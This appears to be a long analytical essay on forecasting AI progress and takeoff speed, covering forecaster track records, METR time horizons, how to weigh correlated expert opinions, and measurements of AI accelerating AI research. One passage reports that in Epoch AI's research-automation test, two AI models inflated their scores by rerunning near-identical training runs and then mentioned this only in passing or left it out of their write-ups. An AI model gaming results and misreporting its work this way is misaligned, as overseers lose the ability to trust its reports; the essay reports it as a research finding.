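Across all 38 questions, the experts (each scored in their own field) and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so knowledge or practice of some kind does help.

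Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules because many were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

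This is a reason to prefer a survey's median to a quotation from any one respondent, however distinguished. But a median only cancels errors that point in different directions, not an error that most respondents share. In the tournament, most forecasters expected too little of AI, so the median was too low as well.

### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Unlike forecasters in 2022, the members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had seen ChatGPT and several generations of its successors when they gave their forecasts in late 2025. The median expert forecast a score of 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years early.

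The miss is less serious than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means that GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters on the panel were also less cautious than the rest, expecting at least 60% by 2030.

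The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon at 80% success is a better test because METR's suite has over a hundred tasks. By 8 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, nearly the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

The panel's median looks like a forecast based on the slower long-run trend in time horizons. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, time horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run and about every 135 days in 2025. These rates are for 50% success, but METR finds very similar trends for both success rates. The long-run rate gives 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, almost exactly the panel's median, and the 2025 rate gives 5.6 hours.

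METR's task suite is now too easy to measure the figure precisely. When METR added Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that pace, 3 hours and 6 minutes in early May would have become about nine hours by late November.

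*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a higher but less direct estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September, by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's units. The two estimates are far apart, and neither is a measurement. But both are well above the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by December, and above the 8 hours expected around 2030.

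The largest misses are in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2050. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient approximation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

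AI Impacts' respondents were off by about 24 years on a forecast made three years earlier. LEAP's experts did better, since their 60% was at least above even odds. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, though, that 60% implies only about a 6% chance by the end of 2026.

AI Impacts' respondents also expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, a decade before it could solve a Millennium problem. Electricians still do the wiring. If experts misjudge which tasks are hard for AI by this much, their views on which parts of AI research will be hard to automate deserve some suspicion too. Those views matter for takeoff because a few tasks that AI can't do could hold up the feedback loop.

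### Forecasts that were right or too high

Not every group has underestimated AI by much. In early 2025, 421 people forecast the year's progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were its newsletter readers or social media followers, and half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
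|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
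| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters' record on benchmarks is good. Their median forecast was too low on four of the five, most of all on Cybench, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. They also judged their own uncertainty roughly correctly on benchmarks. Their 80% confidence ranges contained the true value between 70% and 87% of the time for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

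Some of the accuracy came from lucky timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3's scores raised the starting point for FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result on average, and those made after it were a little too high. The forecasts also looked only one year ahead, a much shorter span than LEAP's five years or AI Impacts' decades.

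The people best known for predicting an intelligence explosion did well in the survey. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of a takeoff within a few years, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of about 400, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their large errors were overestimates. Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research. Across the survey, however, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year's benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

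Other careful observers have also overestimated AI progress. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, could handle tasks of about two hours and seventeen minutes at that success rate. Progress that year was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps that the arguments suggested.

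The errors then changed direction again, this time towards underestimating progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the best model in January. After seven weeks, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

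Forecasters' records on AI differ by group. Large panels of academics and superforecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Enthusiasts who forecast a year ahead have come closer on benchmarks, though their median forecast was still too low more often than too high. Correcting an expert's forecast for past errors therefore requires knowing which group the expert resembles.

### What the yardstick measures

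How large a forecast error looks also depends on the measure. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve that relates how long tasks take people to an AI's chance of success. The people it times are new to the project, so someone who knew the work well might do a "two-hour" task much faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changes by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors therefore affect a forecast that time horizons will double every four months less than a forecast that AI will be able to do a given number of hours of human work.

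Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. People who extended the trend from the years when AI was progressing through the easier range might have expected the trend to slow afterwards, but it has not.

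A more basic problem is that most work, unlike METR's original tasks, is not self-contained and can't be marked by a computer. Naam cites company data on the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. His ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with the 26.7 hours he gets by extrapolating METR's chart. He concludes that forecasts built on the chart are badly wrong. But some real tasks may be impossible, which is one objection he discusses. If nobody could do a tenth of the tasks in a company's records as written, AI would have to complete nearly nine-tenths of the rest to reach 80%, and the measured horizon would drop sharply.

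Other tests gave results similar to Naam's, though less dramatic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, though, METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models can therefore score low on work that needs judgement and still be improving at it quickly. Forecasters who were wrong about examinations and programming contests may prove more accurate about research, or their errors about research may only become clear later.

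### Whether errors about AI progress carry over to takeoff

One could argue that people who have underestimated AI for years are probably underestimating takeoff speed too. If their forecasts have always been too low, it makes sense to adjust the next one upward.

The forecasters' reasons strengthen this argument. The superforecasters in METR's 2025 pilot expected various obstacles to soften the effects of a threefold acceleration. Expecting obstacles to slow things down would also naturally explain the 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold. If the same way of thinking produced both forecasts, the failure of the Olympiad forecast is evidence against the one in METR's pilot.

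It is also suspicious that the LEAP panel and AI Impacts' respondents have both revised their forecasts towards faster progress. People who have taken in all the available evidence should not be able to guess which way they will revise their forecasts next. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists a second time how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Any one of these small shifts could be a fair response to news, but a long run of them in the same direction would suggest that forecasters react too slowly.

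In November 2026, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research surprised even forecasters who had expected fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called it "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 AI would be so good at research that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

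The case on the other side is that forecasts of benchmark scores, Olympiad medals and the date of automated research all concern progress towards automation, while takeoff speed depends on what happens afterwards. The same history of progress can lead to very different takeoffs. In the growth model, when research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows r times as fast. Software improvement of 60% a year could therefore come from effort growing by 80% a year with an r of 0.75, or by about 43% a year with an r of 1.39. Once AI does all the research, progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second, so a forecaster could have predicted the 60% perfectly without knowing which to expect.

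Surprises are informative only if we know what caused them. Rapid progress on benchmarks might come from higher spending, which is not evidence about r, or from ideas being easier to find than people thought, which would mean a higher r. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, tries to separate these causes after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He has raised his estimate of the third somewhat, but of the second only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Overall, he updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon and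 moderately towards an explosion following. This seems the right pattern for anyone surprised by the pace of AI, whatever they think of his estimates.

Judging forecasters by their track records may also reward a habit that would make them miss a takeoff, which is staying close to existing trends. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend did as well as or better than human judgement, and forecasters who stay close to trends will tend to score well for as long as the trends last. A fast takeoff would break those trends. Forecasters who predict a break aren't necessarily better judges, since they would have been wrong in every year so far and most predicted breaks never come.

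In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about humanity's long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose long-run views to trust, but the results so far don't allow that. However, the participants were so close in accuracy that a modest correlation would have been hard to detect, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

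The most important test of takeoff forecasts would be takeoff itself, which has not begun. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer will show which group was closer about the arrival of AGI, but if AGI arrives late in the decade, there may be little takeoff to score by 2030.

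## How far expert opinion should change a listener's belief

Nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs, so a listener has to estimate how much evidence an expert's prediction provides. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the chance that an expert would predict a fast takeoff if one were coming, divided by the chance that the expert would predict one if none were coming. Suppose 60% of experts would predict a fast takeoff in the first case and 40% would in the second. The ratio is then 1.5, so hearing one such prediction should multiply the listener's odds of a fast takeoff by 1.5.

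Even a distinguished expert's statement can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who has predicted an intelligence explosion for twenty years, through both fast and slow progress in AI, would probably be predicting it today whether or not one was coming, so hearing the prediction again adds little. Vague statements also have ratios close to 1. An honest expert could say that automated research "could" set off an explosion for as long as the question is open, which will be until shortly before the answer is obvious.

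### Twenty-two experts

A listener who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. One expert's prediction with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 0.375, a 27% chance. If 22 experts, the number who wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, make the same prediction and each has judged independently, the listener multiplies the original odds by 1.5 twenty-two times, a factor of about 7,500, which raises the probability above 99.9%.

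Something has gone wrong here, since 22 people's opinions can't make an unprecedented event nearly certain. The mistake is to treat the experts as independent when they have read the same papers, use the same few growth models and talk to one another. Clemen and Winkler dealt with this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). If n experts' errors all have the same correlation ρ (rho) with one another, together they are worth only as much as this number of independent experts:

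n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 22 experts' opinions have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much evidence as 3 independent opinions (22 divided by 7.3). They multiply the listener's odds by about 3.4, raising the listener's belief from 20% to 46%.

| Correlation between experts | Effective number | Belief after hearing all 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | above 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 46% |
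| 0.6 | 1.6 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |

Adding more experts barely changes the listener's belief. The effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 when the correlation ρ is 0.3, so even a thousand experts would raise this listener's belief only to 49%.

All the inputs are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly experts' judgments about takeoff correlate. The formula is also approximate here, because it comes from averaging numerical estimates, while the example applies it to people who simply say yes. Two reasonable listeners who start with different beliefs can still be far apart after hearing the same 22 experts. With a correlation of 0.3, one who began at 5% would end at 15%, and one who began at 50% would end at 77%.

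The example also assumes that the listener chose the 22 without knowing what they would say, but people sign a joint paper because they agree with it. Enough AI researchers already think the explosion argument is likely correct that an organiser could collect 22 signatures whether or not a takeoff is coming. The chance of success is close to 100% either way, so the ratio for the whole list is close to 1. A particular signature can still be some evidence if the listener would have expected that person to refuse.

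A listener who picks experts at random also has to count the experts who disagree. With the figures above, a denial that a fast takeoff is coming has a ratio of 40% to 60%, which exactly cancels one prediction that it is. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% of respondents rated the explosion argument unlikely and 29% rated it likely, so a simple count would lower the listener's belief. When experts give probabilities, it is better to combine them than to count the experts on each side, because a researcher who gives an argument a 30% chance isn't denying it, and a listener who started at 5% should probably move up on hearing that number.

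### Combining forecasts that conflict

Suppose researchers at AI companies give a fast takeoff a 60% chance and academics give it 5%. The obvious way to combine these estimates is to average them, which gives 32.5%. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) showed that a mixture of two forecasts of airline traffic could have smaller errors than either one. *Combining Forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of about 200 later works, found that plain averages often did as well as more sophisticated methods.

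The listener could instead average the odds by multiplying them together and taking the square root. This gives 22%, because the method gives more weight to forecasts near zero. Neither method is always right.

Weights based on a short track record are often so unreliable that equal weights do better, and neither group has a track record on takeoff. The specialists have a better record on AI benchmarks, but that is weak evidence about takeoff. Counting one group double would give 42% or 23%, depending on the group.

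An average of forecasts can also be too close to 50%, as Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). If two doctors each put the chance of a disease at 70% after looking at different tests, the chance is probably above 70%, since each doctor lacks evidence that the other has. If both looked at the same scan, it stays at about 70%. Most experts on takeoff are looking at the same evidence, so there is little reason to push their average towards 0% or 100%.

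Philosophers have asked what experts themselves should do when they discover that they disagree. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the *equal weight view*, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Thomas Kelly had argued against this kind of view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He holds that if only one of two people has reasoned correctly from the evidence, that person has better grounds for their belief, and discovering the disagreement doesn't change that.

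Kelly may be right about the experts, but his point is of little use to a listener who can't tell which of them reasoned correctly. For that listener, giving the experts equal weight is a sensible place to start. Elga also points out that real disputes are messier than the restaurant bill example, because people who disagree about one thing often disagree about many connected things and so don't regard each other as equally reliable. This applies to takeoff, where someone who expects an intelligence explosion usually also thinks the sceptics are wrong about benchmarks and about how far current methods will go. The two camps could therefore fail to converge even if both are acting in good faith.

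### Looking for the premise

Averaging expert estimates discards the reason for their disagreement, which a listener may be able to investigate. Suppose the two groups above agree that a fast takeoff has a 70% chance if AI research can keep speeding up without many more chips, and a 3% chance if it can't. The company researchers are 85% sure that it can, while the academics are only 3% sure. The difference between their 60% and 5% estimates for a fast takeoff then comes entirely from their disagreement about chips. A listener who studies that question and settles on 40% should give a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. This is close to the simple average, but the listener also knows that new evidence about the need for chips would change it.

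CSET tried something like this at an expert workshop in July 2025, setting out the assumptions behind people's different expectations for automated research and the evidence that could help decide between them. METR took a quantitative approach in its pilot survey, asking whether AI that outperforms people on month-long research projects would bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together.

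The search for the premise behind a disagreement doesn't always succeed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes how people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks discussing whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate was about 20% and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, and the discussion hardly changed either. People's estimates may come from a general sense of how the world works that no single premise captures. The technical premises of an intelligence explosion are narrower, though, and evidence on some of them is starting to appear.

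### When reasons replace opinions

If a mechanic says that a car's brake pads are worn, the owner has a reason to worry. If the owner then measures the pads and knows how thick they should be, the mechanic's opinion gives no further information about whether the brakes are unsafe. Statisticians say that the measurement *screens off* the opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to experts in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). An expert's authority is evidence because experts tend to have good reasons, so a listener who can see and judge those reasons no longer needs the authority.

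A listener can easily count the same evidence twice, once directly and once through experts' reactions to it. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward, Davidson revised his view of the feedback loop, and Christiano gave the assessment as one reason for his alarm. Mowshowitz adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Much of this is a response to a single document, so anyone who has read METR's findings and adjusted their beliefs has already used most of the evidence behind these reactions.

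A listener who knows an expert's reasons can disregard the expert's opinion itself only if the listener can judge those reasons as well as the expert can. Someone who understands a growth model in outline but can't tell whether its data are good should still give some weight to the opinions of people who can. The expert's opinion also deserves weight when it rests on evidence the listener hasn't seen.

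The private evidence on takeoff is substantial. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A reader who wants to use that evidence must rely on METR's judgment.

An example from August gives some idea of how much such evidence is worth. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version therefore gave outsiders roughly the right figure but too much certainty that it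 was below two.

That difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders' forecasts were less accurate than Anthropic's public statement. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. So inside knowledge seems to have some value. But access to all the evidence wouldn't settle the matter. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and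 that Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain about it too.

### Measurements of how much work AI does

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also cite OpenAI's report in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

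These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast AI improves. If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI under closer supervision also helps with the other 74%. It could be smaller if part of the 26% is work nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Anthropic also sets its own definitions of a unit of work and of high-level supervision.

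Two data points are too few to establish a trend, even with a rise as steep as 1% to 26%. A straight line through them reaches 100% around November 2027. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when something new replaces something old, passes 90% in January 2027. Both projections depend on the remaining work being no harder to hand over than the work AI has already taken on, but companies tend to automate the easy parts first.

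Counting code is an even more misleading way to measure productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude writes much of the code, and the engineer directs and reviews it. When code is easier to produce, people also use it for less valuable purposes, so eight times as much code is much less than eight times as valuable. Thomas Kwa estimates in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

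Another approach is to survey the staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR's own research has shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anecdotes are no substitute because people mostly report successes, as METR (2026) pointed out in July.

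### METR's measurement of the pace

METR's autumn assessment is better evidence because it covered results as well as effort. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

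The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up in Anthropic's progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

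The result depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for that drop are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

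Using only released models also makes the acceleration harder to see. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks adding private information about Anthropic's internal models rules that out, and it raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

An index of benchmark scores has no natural unit, so if scores rise twice as fast, AI is not necessarily becoming useful or dangerous twice as fast. Most benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may be weak evidence of progress on open-ended research.

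Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not be the reason. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain it, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The published evidence for the 80% is thin because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A single idea like that can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

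### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's result is more dramatic than it sounds. She reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

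Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the growth, the contribution from algorithms must triple for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need even more help to keep up the new pace after several months. Cotra therefore estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed. Anthropic's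 staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

People are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, so the agreement between the figures of ten and twelve is less reassuring than it looks. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and its middle step depends heavily on how much labour contributes. If labour accounted for two-thirds of the contribution instead of half, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take only about four times as much labour. If it accounted for one-third, it would take about sixteen times as much.

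The same assumption also weakens the case for an explosion. If making researchers ten times faster has only doubled overall progress, large further increases in labour will also have modest effects while the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. Under Cotra's square-root rule, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would take a hundred times the labour, which millions of AI researchers might provide. But the tenfold figure, which a reader may find alarming, assumes that research is hard to accelerate with labour alone.

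Cotra thinks the effect could nonetheless compound very quickly, because better AI would keep speeding up the people who build it. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration keeps compounding, which sceptics dispute.

### Epoch's test of independent research

The clearest evidence that AI can't yet run the research loop by itself comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch picked a method from a recent paper by human researchers. The method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch then asked two AI models that had never seen the paper to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

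GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, while Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a generous count, but its technique made training much slower, and it seems to have copied the useful parts from existing methods. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show they knew what this would do. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

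Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles for AI.

This test measures whether one AI agent can carry out a whole research project alone. Its main weakness is that it covers only one discovery, which had already succeeded. Journals and conferences don't publish most failed ideas, so a typical human researcher with the same budget might not have found the method either. A fairer comparison would give people the same task. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

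Epoch's and METR's results are compatible, because AI could double the pace of progress while still needing people to choose the problems and catch the mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes current practice similarly, with AI writing code, running experiments and sometimes proposing ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But the argument for an explosion concerns what happens once AI does nearly everything, so Epoch's test is more relevant to it than METR's.

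### Chips and waiting time

Even AI that could do all the research would have to wait for its experiments to finish. In 2025, Forethought made the technical case for an explosion, arguing that r in the growth model probably exceeds 1. It accepted that a fixed stock of chips and the months needed to train each new generation of AI would slow progress, but thought researchers could plausibly find ways around both.

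Training time limits how much AI can speed up its own development. Suppose a new generation of AI takes nine months, with six months of research followed by three of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle still takes 3.6 months, so progress is only two and a half times as fast. Even infinitely fast research would make it only three times as fast. To go faster than that, a company has to shorten the training by using more chips, finding more efficient methods or improving its existing model instead of starting again.

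Companies have good reasons to try all of these, so the present figures are an unreliable guide. Laboratories settled on long training runs and large experiments when researchers were scarce and expensive. Nobody knows how far millions of AI researchers could make do with fewer experiments, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion depends on this.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the idea that a chip shortage is about to stop the process. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, when labour would outgrow the supply of chips by far more than it has so far. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

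### Naam's estimate of the loop

In September, the writer Ramez Naam made a broader criticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to stay extremely rapid compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

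For example, if AI gets 10% better and is then used for AI research, a feedback loop that just sustained itself would produce another 10% gain, and another after that. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, the second gain is only 1% to 2%, and each later gain is smaller still. In total, the feedback adds between a ninth and a quarter of the original improvement, which would help an AI company but would not be an explosion.

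Naam argues that the loop is weak because impressive gains in AI capability have required exponentially more resources, ideas get harder to find, and some of AI's help may be going into maintaining the old pace of progress. If research is getting steadily harder, AI could take over much of the work just when progress would otherwise have slowed, so a company could report a huge rise in automation without any acceleration.

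Part of Naam's case soon became outdated. Less than six weeks after he wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, METR published its estimate of a doubling. That is more acceleration than his reading of the public data suggested, though it isn't runaway acceleration and so doesn't refute him. His estimate also shares a weakness with more optimistic ones, because it uses data from when people did most of the research to predict what would happen when they do almost none. Naam himself says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

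### What the measurements do to the odds

The likelihood ratio works for measurements as well as opinions. If an explosion were a few years away, the chance that the pace would have doubled by now might be, say, 80%. If automation were instead heading for diminishing returns or a chip shortage, the chance might be perhaps 40%. METR's finding would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the belief of the listener who started at 20% to 33%.

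Epoch's result is weak evidence against an explosion. The chance that models couldn't match a good human discovery in 2026 is perhaps 90% in a world without an explosion and 70% in a world with one, which brings the listener back to about 28%. These percentages are as invented as the ones for the 22 experts, but a listener can argue about them by looking at benchmarks, budgets and experiments, without having to decide whom to trust.

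Neither finding has a large likelihood ratio, because both mainly concern whether AI can speed up research while people are still involved. Stronger evidence would be the pace doubling again while computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. That would be fairly likely if the loop could sustain itself and unlikely if limits on chips or diminishing returns were about to stop it.

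## How far safety research lags behind AI capabilities

The case for worry is that AI progress is getting faster and that safety research can't keep up. The second claim is harder to check, because people who make it may be comparing quite different things.

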